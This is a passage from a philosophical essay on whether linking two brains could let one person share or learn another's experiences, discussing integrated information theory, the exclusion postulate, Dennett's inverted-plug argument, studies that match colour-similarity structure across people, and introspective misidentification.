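Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about a part's state in bits, and H(A,B) is the entropy of the two parts together. Since the noise in A cannot have come from B, any match between A and B must come from A's effect on B. We then measure B's effect on A in the same way and add the two results. We repeat this for every way of dividing the group. Phi is the total for the division whose total is lowest relative to the size of its parts.

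Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position. If a coin toss sets A, B's next position reveals the result, which is one bit. The same holds from B to A, so phi is two bits. If we add a second pair of switches with no wires to the first, dividing the four switches into the two pairs breaks no connection, so phi for all four together is zero. They are two systems with two bits each. Without a cable between them, Ada and Ben are also two systems, on a much larger scale.

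Tononi then modeled a divided brain as two groups of eight elements, each wired somewhat like a small cortex, with links between the groups standing for the callosum. He calculated a phi of 72 bits for all sixteen elements with the links in place, and 61 bits for each group of eight with the links cut.

In this version of the theory, a group is a subject if its phi is above zero and no larger group that contains it has a higher phi. The sixteen linked elements therefore make one subject, and the groups of eight within it are not subjects because the whole has a higher phi. If the links are removed, each group of eight becomes a separate subject.

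Running the model in reverse shows how a link could merge Ada and Ben. Assume that each group has 61 bits from its own internal connections throughout, and that the links between the groups start weak and slowly get stronger. While the links are weak, the easiest place to divide the sixteen elements is between the two groups, so phi for the whole is the information that crosses the links. That might be 10 bits at first and 30 later. When it passes 61, the whole has more phi than either group, and a single subject replaces Ada and Ben.

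The merged subject has 72 bits, far fewer than the 122 the two groups had in total. If Ada and Ben merged in these proportions, the new subject would be only slightly more conscious than each of them was before. We don't know whether real brains would behave this way, because nobody can calculate phi for anything as large as a brain.

### Adding fibres one at a time

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has developed the theory with Tononi, turned this into a thought experiment he calls brain-bridging. He described it in a June 2025 debate with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*. In it, engineers add fibres between Koch's brain and Egnor's, up to about 200 million. At first, Koch remains Koch but also sees what Egnor sees, as if through augmented-reality glasses. Once the number of fibres passes a threshold,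 both men disappear and are replaced by a single mind with four hemispheres, two mouths, four arms and four legs. Koch had told the same story about himself and his interviewer, Hans Busstra, in organism.earth's *DMT and Integrated Information Theory* (2025).

The story reverses a prediction in Tononi and Koch (2015), *Consciousness*. They predict that if one person's callosum were gradually weakened, a minimal change in the traffic between the hemispheres would at some point suddenly split one experience into two. Koch's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes the result as "Two conscious minds in one skull." Ordinary conversation falls well short of the threshold for merging. Two people talking affect each other, so the pair has some phi, but much less than each brain has alone.

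The first stage Koch describes is rendering. In Tononi's model, pathways from the senses can affect what a subject experiences without becoming part of the subject, because little crosses from them compared with what the subject integrates. Below the threshold, Egnor's brain would affect Koch's experience in the same way, as an extra eye would, without becoming part of him.

In the 2015 version of the theory, Ada and Ben could merge only if the fibres ran both ways, because every part of a conscious system must both affect the rest and be affected by it. If signals travelled only from Ada to Ben, the two brains together would have a phi of zero however many fibres connected them, and Ben would go on rendering. Tononi and Koch also hold that a silent neuron still contributes to consciousness, because its silence makes some past and future states of the system more likely than others, whereas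 a neuron disabled by a drug contributes nothing. So Ada and Ben could merge through a cable that carried hardly any impulses at the time, provided that it could carry them.

The theory also allows a subject's border to move so that it takes in only part of a brain. In another of Tononi's models, three groups of four elements, standing for vision, hearing and more general functions, form one subject with 61 bits. When he switches off the hearing group, the subject shrinks to the other two groups and keeps 57 bits. A lopsided link might similarly detach some of Ada's colour cortex from her and attach it to Ben. He would gain an experience of red at the moment she lost hers, much as Frege described an idea vanishing from one consciousness while an idea appears in another.

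Egnor replied to Koch that Krista and Tatiana Hogan were born with joined brains, yet have different personalities and often disagree. He takes this as evidence that the intellect is immaterial. Koch answered that the bridge between the twins joins only their thalami, and that each girl has her own pair of cortical hemispheres. This answers Egnor well, because separate cortices are enough to explain separate intellects. It also means that the twins can't be used as evidence for the thought experiment, because nobody knows how near the threshold their bridge brings them. Koch added that joining the twins' prefrontal areas would result in a single intellect. This is a strange choice of location, since supporters of IIT expect to find the seat of experience mainly towards the back of the brain, though he may have been thinking of reasoning and not of experience in general.

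### Why should overlapping systems compete?

Tononi's 2004 paper allows subjects to overlap. When the links in his model are weak, each group of eight is a subject, and so is the pair, though it has only a few bits. A faint third mind that included both Ada and Ben would then exist alongside them, like the further subject in Roelofs's case of the radio transmitters. The paper also allows two subjects to share an element when neither subject contains the other. If Ada's colour area could be part of both her and Ben in this way, they might share her experience of red.

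Later versions of the theory rule out both the faint third mind and sharing. Under their exclusion postulate, only the system with the highest phi among overlapping systems is conscious. A link between Ada and Ben can then produce only rendering or merging.

Tononi and Koch begin their argument for the postulate with the experience of someone looking at a bedroom that contains a blue book. The experience has definite content, which includes colour but not the person's blood pressure. Since experience is definite in this way, they argue, the physical system behind it must be definite too, with certain elements in it and the rest outside.

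David Chalmers and Mørch have both pointed out that experiences with definite borders can still overlap, as the sharp-edged circles in a Venn diagram do. If a second subject in the bedroom had all of the person's experience except the colours, its experience would be just as definite. The person would have no way of noticing this second subject, because introspection shows each subject what is in its own experience, not how many other subjects there are.

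The postulate therefore needs other support. Tononi and Koch argue that without it we would count causes twice. If Ada and the pair were both conscious, the difference that one neuron in her cortex makes to what happens next would contribute to two minds. But this is an error only if someone adds the two contributions together. Likewise, in Roelofs's example of body weight, the error is adding the weight of the parts to the weight of the whole.

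They also appeal to Ockham's razor, arguing that one conscious system is simpler than many overlapping ones that would make no further difference to anything. This is somewhat persuasive. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, grants that exclusion reduces the number of conscious things, but objects that it increases the number of kinds of thing, because the same arrangement of matter can then be either conscious or not, depending on its surroundings.

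### The last fibre

Suppose Ada and Ben are one fibre short of Koch's threshold, and both have rich experiences. A technician connects one more fibre, and both cease to exist. Michael Cerullo and Eric Schwitzgebel, among others, find it incredible that so small a change could do this.

Adding one fibre to millions would hardly affect what either brain did next. A supporter of IIT might compare the threshold to the freezing point of water, but water behaves differently once it freezes. Ada's mouth would still produce the words that she felt fine, that she was still Ada, and that the red looked the same as before. Schwitzgebel objects that exclusion makes consciousness nearly irrelevant to behaviour. According to Blackmon, Terence Horgan has raised a similar worry about societies, whose members would all become unconscious if their interactions ever gave the group a higher phi than any of them.

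In these examples something does change in the brains that lose consciousness, even if it is very small. Blackmon's own argument removes the change. Applied to Ada, it runs as follows:

1. Ada has merged with Ben. The part of her brain that used to be conscious by itself now belongs to a larger system with a higher phi, so by the exclusion postulate it is no longer a subject.
2. Somewhere else there is an exact duplicate of that part. Its wires don't lead to another brain. They lead to a simple device that plays back, at the right moments, the very signals that Ben's brain is sending to Ada's.
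3. The duplicate belongs to no larger system with a higher phi, since the device only plays a recording and nothing the duplicate does affects it. So the duplicate is a subject.
4. The two pieces of brain are physically identical and go through the same states for the same reasons. One is conscious and the other is not.

Blackmon concludes that under IIT consciousness isn't intrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on things outside whatever is conscious. Body temperature is intrinsic, because a perfect duplicate of you would have the same temperature, whereas you can stop being the most attractive person at a party when somebody else walks in. Under IIT, consciousness is more like the second case, which is awkward for a theory whose first principle is that experience exists for itself, independently of anything outside.

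He points out another odd consequence. If Ada knows that she is conscious and that IIT is true, she can infer that she is not part of anything in the universe with a higher phi, so she would learn a lot about the universe from introspection. The piece of brain inside the merged system would go through the same steps and wrongly reach the same conclusion.

Supporters of IIT have several replies. Tononi and Koch note that physicists often state laws in terms of a maximum or minimum, as in the principle of least action. This shows that a law can reasonably involve a maximum, but it does not address Blackmon's complaint that consciousness depends on a comparison with other systems. Mørch offers a more ambitious defence, suggesting that we give up the assumption that more basic physical properties make up consciousness. Consciousness would then be a fundamental property that Ada has or lacks in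 herself, and her surroundings would only help determine whether she has it. Blackmon answers that this changes what consciousness is made of but leaves it just as dependent on the comparison. Whether that matters depends on how strictly one reads the word "intrinsic", but the theory still implies that two identical pieces of brain can differ in whether they are conscious, which most people will find hard to believe.

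Supporters could also change the postulate, which is one of two repairs that *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* considers for a different problem. Blackmon would drop it altogether and accept that each of us shares a skull with many overlapping minds. Without the postulate, Ada and Ben in Koch's story would still exist inside the four-hemisphere mind, each with the experiences they had before. The large mind would share Ada's red with her and Ben's ache with him. Ada would still have no ache, and Ben would gain no new experience either.

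The arguments for exclusion therefore seem weaker than the rest of the theory requires. If someone's callosum failed slowly but their mind split suddenly, that would be strong evidence that the number of subjects can change at a threshold. It wouldn't show that the subject exclusion picks out is the only one there, because a fainter, overlapping mind with no independent way to speak couldn't report its existence.

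### One broadcast or two

Global workspace theory gives a different test. It ties consciousness to broadcasting, so whether Ada and Ben are one subject or two should depend on whether they have one broadcasting system or two. If red ignites activity throughout Ada's brain but that activity stops at the cable, they have two. If anything that ignites in one brain also spreads through the other and displaces whatever was competing for attention there, they share a single workspace. Ben could not then dwell on his knee while Ada was absorbed in the tomato.

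This is close to Sotala and Valpola's condition that each brain can tip the balance in the other. Unlike IIT, it implies that a cable that could carry signals but doesn't would not merge the two subjects. It also avoids Schwitzgebel's complaint, because a merger would make a large difference to what the two bodies could do. For instance, they could no longer hold separate conversations if each conversation needed the workspace.

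The test is less definite than phi, however. Suppose that nine out of ten ignitions cross the cable and the tenth stays on one side. One could say that Ada and Ben merge and separate many times a minute, or that they have mostly merged, and the theory doesn't seem to favour either description. Perhaps there is no fact about how many workspaces there are, just as there may be no fact about how many clouds there are while two drift together.

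Parfit thought that survival could be a matter of degree, and Sotala and Valpola describe joining in the same way. Many people would welcome this view because it means that no single last fibre has to turn two subjects into one. But experiences seem to allow less vagueness than clouds do. Either somebody experiences the fridge's hum and the aching knee together or nobody does, and it is hard to imagine somebody half experiencing them together.

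If unity is transitive and there is always a fact about whether two experiences are unified, merging has to be sudden on any theory, because as soon as one of Ada's experiences is unified with one of Ben's, all of their experiences are unified. Some single fibre must therefore complete the merger, and IIT is unusual only in specifying, in principle, which one. A critic who finds it absurd that one last fibre could merge two subjects has to give up one of the two assumptions.

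Giving up transitivity allows merging to happen in stages. Ada and Ben might share the red first, then the hum, and then the ache, until neither had anything that the other lacked. Sharing would then be a stage of merging, so Mørch's argument would rule out both sharing and this gradual route. Giving up the other assumption means accepting that unity has borderline cases. Neither option is comfortable, but both seem easier to accept than the idea that only one of two identical pieces of brain is conscious. If Ada and Ben did merge, the loss of the two earlier subjects would therefore more likely be gradual or indeterminate than instantaneous.

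### What Ben could bring back

Once the merger is complete, however it came about, the new subject is acquainted with the red, the hum and the ache. Sotala and Valpola call the subject formed from Albert and Bob "Albob", and suggest that he may well feel like both men, because he remembers both lives. But Albob doesn't learn what it is like to be somebody else, and Albert and Bob no longer exist to learn it. By the standards of IIT, Ben would experience nothing during an hour of merging, as in an hour of dreamless sleep.

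Then the surgeons disconnect the cable. Sotala and Valpola expect two minds to reappear, each without access to what the other knows. Anything Ben keeps from Ada must have reached his brain during the merger and stayed there.

Some of the merged subject's experience would probably be remembered after the brains separated. On Sotala and Valpola's account, a stimulus enters long-term memory when it activates the whole cortex, including the regions connected to the hippocampus, where new memories form. The joined brains have two hippocampi each, and whatever the new subject attended to would presumably reach all four. Sotala and Valpola also cite mammals that sleep with one hemisphere at a time. The hemisphere that was asleep doesn't remember what happened until both have been awake together, which suggests that memories can travel between them. Ben might therefore wake up with vivid memories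 of a tomato he had never seen and of having had four legs.

Whether Ben remembers the tomato depends partly on what we mean by "remember". Parfit used Sydney Shoemaker's notion of quasi-memory. Someone has a quasi-memory if they seem to remember an experience that somebody, possibly another person, really had, and that experience caused the apparent memory in the right way. Ben would quasi-remember the new subject's experience of red, not Ada's, because Ada was not having any experiences of her own while the tomato was in view.

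Ben's memory of the merger may not even preserve the colour. Tononi points out that damage to the cortical areas for colour removes the ability to see, remember, imagine or dream in colour. Remembering a colour therefore seems to require one's own colour cortex. During the merger, the red came from Ada's side of the joined brain, but Ben has only his own side to recall it with. If Ada's red was a different type of experience from his, as in Locke's story of the violets and marigolds, his brain would probably recreate it in his own colours. His memory would then be a delayed rendering, and he would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that her red was just like his.

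After the separation, a judgement might be easier to remember than a colour. Suppose both bodies look at the tomato during the merger. The new subject has a red from Ada's visual cortex and a red from Ben's in one experience, and can compare them like two paint samples. If it concludes that Ada's is slightly more orange, Ben can remember that conclusion afterwards, even if he can no longer picture the difference. He would know something about Ada's colours that he could not have learned by talking to her. He would know it by description, relying on the judgement of a subject who was acquainted with both reds and whose reasoning he can partly recall.

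The conclusion concerns the colours as they were in the joined brain, though. Tononi holds that the quality of an experience depends on relations throughout the system that has it, so the same neurons would produce a different experience if those relations changed. Joining two brains changes many of those relations. If he is right, the operation may have altered both reds before anybody could compare them, and even a reliable memory of a perfect match would not establish whether Ada and Ben had seen the same red before the operation.

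## What the receiver could know about the source

A merged subject could compare two reds, but neither Ada nor Ben would be there to do it. Most people who imagine a mind-meld want Ben to survive it and to learn something about Ada. Suppose, then, that the cable is on and they remain two people. Ada looks at the tomato, Ben closes his eyes, and he experiences red. There are still three things he might not know:

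- The quality of Ada's experience, meaning its type. Does the tomato look to her as it now looks to him?
- The token. Is this red the very one that Ada has, or another that her signals caused?
- The owner. Whose experience is it?

People can know some of these without the others. If Ada and Ben both have hay fever, each knows fairly well how the other's itching eyes feel, but only from their own itching. A neurologist watching Ada's scan can pick out the experience she had at noon and know that it was hers without any idea how it felt.

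### Which way round the plug goes

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) considers a machine like the one in the film *Brainstorm*, which feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. With his eyes closed, the receiver accurately reports everything the source is looking at, except that he finds the sky yellow and the grass red. This seems to prove that colours look different to the two of them. Then a technician pulls out the plug, turns it 180 degrees and pushes it back in. Now the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass.

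Nothing about the machine indicates which orientation of the plug is right. The obvious method, turning the plug until the two people's reports agree, leaves Locke's puzzle about the violets and marigolds unsolved, because the two people in that puzzle already give matching reports. Dennett concludes that nobody could compare two people's experiences "even with perfect technology".

Ben's report depends on two unknowns. He will say that Ada's sky is blue if her colours are like his and the plug is straight, but also if her colours are the reverse of his and the plug is reversed too. His report can't show which is the case, and neither can more reports through the same plug.

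### Memory as another cable

Philosophers had hoped to avoid this problem by imagining one person who has both experiences. Suppose Ada wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow, and nobody else has noticed a change. She seems entitled to conclude that her colour experiences have switched.

Dennett replies that surgeons could have caused her surprise in two ways. They might have crossed the signals early on, for instance in the optic nerve, so that the sky really does look to her as lemons used to. Or they might have left her vision alone and crossed the links her brain uses to compare today's colours with remembered ones. The sky would then look as it always did, but she would misremember how it used to look. She would wake up astonished either way. Her memory connects her to her earlier experiences much as the cable connects Ben to Ada's, and she can't inspect that connection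 either.

A surgeon could inspect the link and tell the receiver which connections were crossed. But Dennett describes a case where even an outside examination can't determine what someone experiences. Surgeons invert the taste connections of a coffee taster called Chase, so that sugar tastes salty to him. Over time he recovers and passes every test as he did before the operation. Physiologists then discover that his brain adjusted the process that compares tastes with memories. Sugar may still taste salty to Chase, with his memories altered to match. Or the comparison may happen before the taste becomes conscious, in which case sugar tastes sweet again. The physiological facts fit both explanations, and Chase can't tell which is true.

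Ben would be in the same position after the months of tuning that Hirstein's surgery requires. If he calls Ada's sky yellow in the first week and blue by the sixth month, it may have come to look blue to him, or it may look the same as before and he may have lost track of what he used to call yellow.

Dennett goes further and argues that experience has no qualia, properties that are supposed to be private, indescribable and directly known to whoever has them. The cases of Chase and the plug don't establish this. They show that a person's word is not enough to settle how two experiences compare, and that wiring diagrams are not enough without a theory of where in the brain the experience occurs. Someone with good independent reasons to accept such a theory could say which side of the memory comparison Chase's taste is on, but nobody has such a theory yet.

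### Setting the plug by anatomy

Hirstein's surgical design suggests a way to choose the plug's orientation without asking anybody what they see. His surgeons attach each fibre from Ada's brain to the matching position in Ben's, so anatomy would determine the orientation. This works only if colours are laid out the same way in different people's brains.

To some extent, different people's brains respond to colour in the same way. *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific* (Bannert and Bartels, 2025) reports brain scans of 15 people with normal colour vision, taken while they looked at rings in three colours at two levels of brightness. The researchers trained software to recognise the colours from some people's brain activity and then tested it on others. To locate corresponding points in each new brain, they mapped how it responded to different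 positions in the visual field. The software could then predict which colour the new person was seeing, although it had never been given that person's responses to colour. The colour maps differ from one visual area to the next but are consistent from person to person, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics (*The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*).

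A technician with these maps could reject a plug that joined the patches favouring red in Ada's visual cortex to the patches favouring green in Ben's. The maps are much too coarse for Hirstein's purposes, because the scanner averages activity over millimetres of tissue, while his surgeons have millions of separate fibres to place. They also don't cover Ben's prefrontal lobes, which Hirstein's plug would join to Ada's sensory cortex, and a common layout in visual cortex doesn't imply one there. Bannert says in Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* that the results do not establish that one person's red looks the same as another's.

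Turning the plug would also have different effects in different designs. If a cable ran from Ada's colour area to Ben's, turning the plug would change which of Ben's colour neurons fired, and so presumably which colour he saw. In Hirstein's later design, the colour is a state of Ada's sensory cortex, which turning the plug wouldn't affect. It would change only how Ben's executive processes sort the colour and compare it with ones he remembers. He might experience exactly the blue that Ada does and sincerely call it yellow, as she would after the memory surgery. If Hirstein is right about colour, Ben could still share Ada's experience through a badly set plug, but his reports of what it was like would be unreliable.

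### Colours that can't trade places

Another reply is that most wrong orientations would be detectable. In a 1999 paper on colour and consciousness, the psychologist Stephen Palmer asked which colours could be swapped without changing what people say and do. A swap can go undetected only if it preserves the relations between colours, and many swaps do not. Yellow, for instance, is most vivid when it is light, and blue when it is fairly dark. If the plug swapped only these hues, Ada's lemon would reach Ben as a blue as light and vivid as the lemon's yellow. He has never seen such a blue, and he would probably say so.

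Palmer found that reversing the whole rainbow would be detectable, but that three other swaps might not be. The first exchanges red with green, the second exchanges both blue with yellow and black with white, and the third combines the first two. Even these could be detectable if colour categories are taken into account. Dark orange looks like a distinct colour, brown, whereas dark yellowish green just looks like a darker green, so someone whose reds and greens were swapped might put the boundaries between colours in unusual places.

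The brain's responses to colours are asymmetric too. *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color in the primate visual cortex* (2024) reports brain scans of four macaques looking at pairs of opposite colours. In the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, the response to red was 0.21% above baseline and the response to green 0.13%. The response to black was 0.24% and to white 0.12%. Blue also produced a stronger response than yellow, but that difference could have been due to chance. If human brains are similar, even a plug that exchanged only red and green would deliver strong signals where Ben's brain normally receives weak ones.

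So Dennett's technician has more evidence than two people's colour words. She could try each orientation and keep the one that preserved the relations between colours, but she could not work out the colours themselves from those relations. Similarly, if a choir sings a tune three notes higher than written, every note changes but the intervals between them stay the same. Palmer accepted a limit of this kind, and held that behaviour can reveal how a person's colour experiences are related but not what they are like beyond that.

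### Matching colours without their names

If the relations are uneven enough, they should be sufficient to match one person's colours with another's, even when nobody knows which colour is which. Suppose Ada judges red and orange to be 1 step apart, orange and green 3 steps, and red and green 4. Ben judges the same colours, but someone has replaced their names with X, Y and Z. He puts X and Y 3 steps apart, Y and Z 1 step, and X and Z 4. For any way m of matching Ada's colours to Ben's, we can calculate how badly their distances disagree:

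mismatch = Σ (d_Ada(i, j) − d_Ben(m(i), m(j)))²

The sum runs over every pair of colours, i and j. If we match red with X, orange with Y and green with Z, the mismatch is (1 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² + (4 − 4)² = 8. If we match red with Z, orange with Y and green with X, it is zero, and no other matching gives zero. We can therefore identify Z as red from the distances alone. But if both people had put orange exactly halfway between red and green, swapping red and green would leave the mismatch at zero.

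Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with 93 colours. Online, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people judged how similar pairs of colours were. There were 4,371 possible pairs and each person judged at most 162, so the researchers pooled the judgements of 128 people at a time. They then compared one pool with another using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, a method that searches for a good match without trying all of the more than 10^144 ways to match 93 colours one to one. It also allows a colour to match several others with different probabilities. They made each kind of comparison 20 times with different random groups.

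| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour in best three | Same colour in best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with typical colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The mixed comparisons failed even though the two groups' judgements were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.66 in one example. The colour-blind participants, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green, put reddish and greenish colours close together, and this local difference apparently disrupted the whole match.

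This means that colour relations are asymmetric enough for the technician to work out the orientation of the plug, at least approximately. It is less helpful for Ada and Ben, because pooling hides differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching one person with another would take more than 4,000 judgements from each, which would be tedious but possible.

Locke's puzzle would remain even if Ada and Ben matched perfectly on all those judgements. If Ada's colours differ from Ben's but have the same relations to each other, they will give the same answer for every pair. Kawakita and colleagues accept this, and treat a match in structure as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. A University of Tokyo press release about their work calls the question of whether people see colours the same way "impossible to answer at present". Other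 researchers have been less careful. According to BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say*, some who found that young children's colour relations closely resemble adults' concluded that children experience colours in almost the same way.

Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to that kind of inference. He argues that if red looks different to you and me, every other colour may look different too, and the structure can still be the same. He also notes that language models produce colour similarities that match those of people with normal vision. The research group had itself shown this for GPT-4, and *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* (2024) adds that the colour-blind participants could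 not be matched with either GPT-4 or people who had typical vision. If matching relations were enough for matching experience, GPT-4's experience of red would be closer to most people's than a colour-blind person's is, which few people would accept on the strength of similarity ratings.

### What is left for the link to reveal

These replies all set the plug by matching something other than experience itself, either the layout of the brain or the relations between colours. As a result, Ben's report of what he sees through the cable adds no evidence about how red looks to Ada. If matching physical structure guarantees matching quality, engineers can find the answer by comparing the two brains before they connect anything. If it doesn't, they can't know that they have set the plug correctly.

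Structure might make a match in quality likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that brains with the same structure have the same colours. They set the plug accordingly, and Ben says that Ada's red looks just like his. This shouldn't make them more confident, because he would have said it even if they were wrong. If Ben's brain renders the signal, he sees his own red, whatever hers is like. If he shares her red, his executive processes receive signals with the same structure as those from his own visual cortex, so he will judge the two reds to be the same. Letting him compare them side by side would avoid relying on his memory, but his judgement would still depend on those signals, so a difference in quality that didn't change any signal couldn't change what he said.

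The dilemma is less damaging in practice because no two brains have exactly the same structure. Ben might notice that Ada's red is slightly more orange even though the engineers' scanners had shown no difference, much as a wine taster may detect a fault that a laboratory missed. That would be new evidence, though a better scanner could in principle have supplied it.

Besides providing evidence about Ada's experience, the link could acquaint Ben with it. Suppose Ada has a fourth type of cone cell in her eyes and sees differences between colours that look identical to him. Tests and scans could establish that her colours vary along an extra dimension. Ben would know this by description, but he would still have no idea what the extra colours were like. If the link let him share one, he would know it by acquaintance. The link is therefore most useful where two people differ. If Ada's and Ben's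 brains match, and people with matching brains have matching colour experiences, Ben can find out how a tomato looks to Ada by looking at one himself.

### Whose experience Ben is having

Suppose Ben sets aside whether the reds match and asks only whether the red he is experiencing is Ada's. He might expect to find out by introspection, the way people ordinarily know their own current mental states. One influential view implies that introspection can lead him to only one answer.

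If Ada and Ben fall off a tandem and land in a heap, Ada might see a bleeding knee and say "My knee is bleeding" when the knee is Ben's. She would be right that a knee is bleeding and wrong only about whose it is. In 1968 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that we can't make this kind of mistake when we introspect. On his view, Ada might say "I am in pain" and be wrong because what she feels is an itch, but she can't be right that there is a pain and wrong only about whose it is. Philosophers call such judgements immune to error through misidentification. Shoemaker held that this immunity is absolute, because to be aware of a pain by introspection is "tautologically" to be aware that one has it oneself. Wittgenstein had said much the same about headaches, and thought it nonsensical to ask people whether they are sure that they are the ones in pain.

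Shoemaker's claim of immunity is most plausible for cautious judgements about what one seems to see, rather than judgements about what one sees. Langland-Hassan, in *Introspective Misidentification* (2015), imagines a telepathic detective, Kruno, who identifies kidnappers by tuning in to what kidnapped children see. After a few drinks, he tunes in by accident and thinks, "I see a suspicious man." In fact a kidnapped child sees the man, and Kruno only seems to. If he had thought "I seem to see a suspicious man", he would have been right. Similarly, Ben would be wrong to say that he sees a tomato in front of him, but not to say that he seems to see one.

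If Shoemaker is right, Ben's cautious judgement is true under rendering, sharing and merging alike, because in each case whoever is speaking is experiencing the red. But the immunity applies only to judgements about oneself. "Ada is having this experience too" could be false, like any judgement about another person, and Ben would have to support it with what he knows about the cable.

### The toy pony

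Langland-Hassan thinks Shoemaker is wrong and that a person could introspect, or be directly aware of, an experience that only somebody else has. His example is based on Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose thalami are connected. In a 2011 magazine article, the journalist Susan Dominus described how Krista, with her mother's hand over her eyes, seemed able to say that someone was holding a toy pony in front of Tatiana. No controlled study had confirmed this. Langland-Hassan argues only that what follows is possible, not that it happens to the twins.

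Tatiana's experience of the pony may cause a second one in Krista's visual cortex, which Krista then introspects. This would be rendering, and Shoemaker could accept it. Alternatively, there may be only one experience, in Tatiana's visual cortex, which Krista's introspective processes reach directly through the bridge between the twins. In a distracted moment, Krista might think, "I am having an experience of a pony." If the experience is Tatiana's alone, Krista is right that it is an experience of a pony and wrong only about whose it is.

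The argument works only if introspection is separate from the experience it reveals, so that one can occur in Krista's brain and the other in Tatiana's. Shoemaker rejects this picture of introspection, but Hirstein and many other theorists accept some version of it. Krista must also be able to introspect Tatiana's experience without it becoming her own. Langland-Hassan calls the contrary view "Midas Touch" because, on that view, whatever a person introspects becomes part of their own mind.

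He has two main reasons to reject Midas Touch. The first is that the experience is not in Krista's brain, and he thinks a causal connection doesn't put it there. If the twins were joined at the shoulder, nobody would say that one girl's arm was also the other's. The second is that the experience is not well integrated with the rest of Krista's mind. Some philosophers think a state outside someone's head can become part of their mind if it is reliably available when they need it. But introspection can happen in an instant, which is too short to establish reliability. We can imagine that the bridge works only now and then, so that Krista occasionally glimpses what Tatiana sees but can't count on it.

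This last step has the strange consequence that whether Ben had an experience at noon would depend on how the cable behaved over a much longer period. The red he introspects is Ada's alone if the cable is unreliable in its first week, but if the cable then works perfectly for a year, the red he introspects may be his too, even if the experience itself hasn't changed.

A more basic objection is that Krista seems to have the experience after all. Langland-Hassan grants that the pony looks more or less the same to both girls, and that the experience contributes in the normal way to what it is like to be Krista. He also accepts that she could feel a pain that was not hers, and that other people would owe it to her to stop that pain. He replies that anyone who objects that this is what having an experience means is assuming the point at issue.

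That reply is fair about the word "having", but it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. If an experience is a state that feels some way to whoever has it, and this one feels some way to Krista, then she has it and the twins share it. The mistake that Langland-Hassan describes is still possible, because Krista could be wrong about whose brain contains the experience or whose beliefs and memories it is integrated with. But she would not be wrong about whether she feels it. Shoemaker's claim therefore seems to hold for whether someone feels an experience, but not for which mind the experience belongs to. Ben can know without investigation that he feels the red, but he would need anatomical evidence to find out whether it occurs in Ada's brain or his.

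### Would the red feel like his own?

Ben might look in the experience itself for a clue about where it came from. Some philosophers hold that every experience includes a felt "mineness" in addition to its quality. Uriah Kriegel, for example, separates the bluish part of seeing the sky from the part that makes the experience *for me*. If there is such a feeling, an experience from Ada might lack it, or might feel like hers.

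*Phenomenally Mine* (Howell and Thompson, 2016) distinguishes several versions of the idea that experiences have a felt mineness. This mineness would have to add something to what an experience is like, and the addition would have to refer to the self. It might differ from person to person, so that Ada's experiences had a distinctive Ada-ness and Ben's had a Ben-ness. Or it might be the same feeling in everyone and refer to whoever has it, as the word "I" refers to whoever says it.

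Only the personal version would help Ben, because he might notice that the red had someone else's stamp. But Howell and Thompson give a good reason to doubt that version. If an exact physical duplicate of Ada is possible, the duplicate would be a different person and so would have a different stamp. Two physically identical people would then have different experiences, and materialism would be false merely because duplicates are possible. A generic mineness avoids this problem, but Ben couldn't use it to work out whose red it was, just as a suitcase labelled "mine" doesn't identify its owner. He would take Ada's red to be his own, whether the generic feeling came with it down the cable or his own executive processes added the feeling when the red arrived.

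Perhaps there is no feeling that an experience is one's own. We always know that our present experiences are happening now, but Howell and Thompson note that this doesn't require a felt "nowness". Similarly, people may take any experience they introspect to be their own, without a feeling that marks it as theirs. Ben would then treat an imported experience of red as his own by default.

The red from the cable might still feel foreign to Ben, since he could not shift it by moving his eyes and it would have nothing to do with the room around him. That feeling would be poor evidence that the red was Ada's. Some people with schizophrenia report that some of their thoughts belong to somebody else, a delusion called thought insertion. *Immunity, Thought Insertion, and The First-Person Concept* describes a long debate over whether these reports refute claims like Shoemaker's. Langland-Hassan thinks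 they don't, because the patients disown states that are their own, whereas Shoemaker's claim rules out only mistaking someone else's state for one's own. He also mentions a woman who, after a stroke, attributed the sensations in her own hand to her niece. If an experience can feel like someone else's when it is entirely one's own, then a rendered red might feel foreign to Ben, and a shared one might feel familiar once he was used to it.

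This leaves the token, which is hard to identify because a person can be acquainted with something without knowing which thing it is. A commuter can sit opposite the mayor every morning for years and never learn that she is the mayor. Ben could likewise be directly aware of the very red that Ada has and think his own brain had produced it. Krista would say the same words about the pony whether there was one experience of it or two. To find out which, she or Ben would need to know how the brains were connected and have a rule for counting experiences, and introspection provides neither. But privacy is a claim about what subjects can be aware of, not what they can prove, so if Ben shares Ada's red, privacy is false even if he goes on believing that the red is his alone.

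## Linking a human brain to a machine

Nobody doubts that Ada has experiences. Ben's difficulty is finding out what they are like and whether the red he sees is one of them. If a machine takes Ada's place, it may have no experiences at all. Some people have proposed finding out whether it does by connecting a human brain to it.

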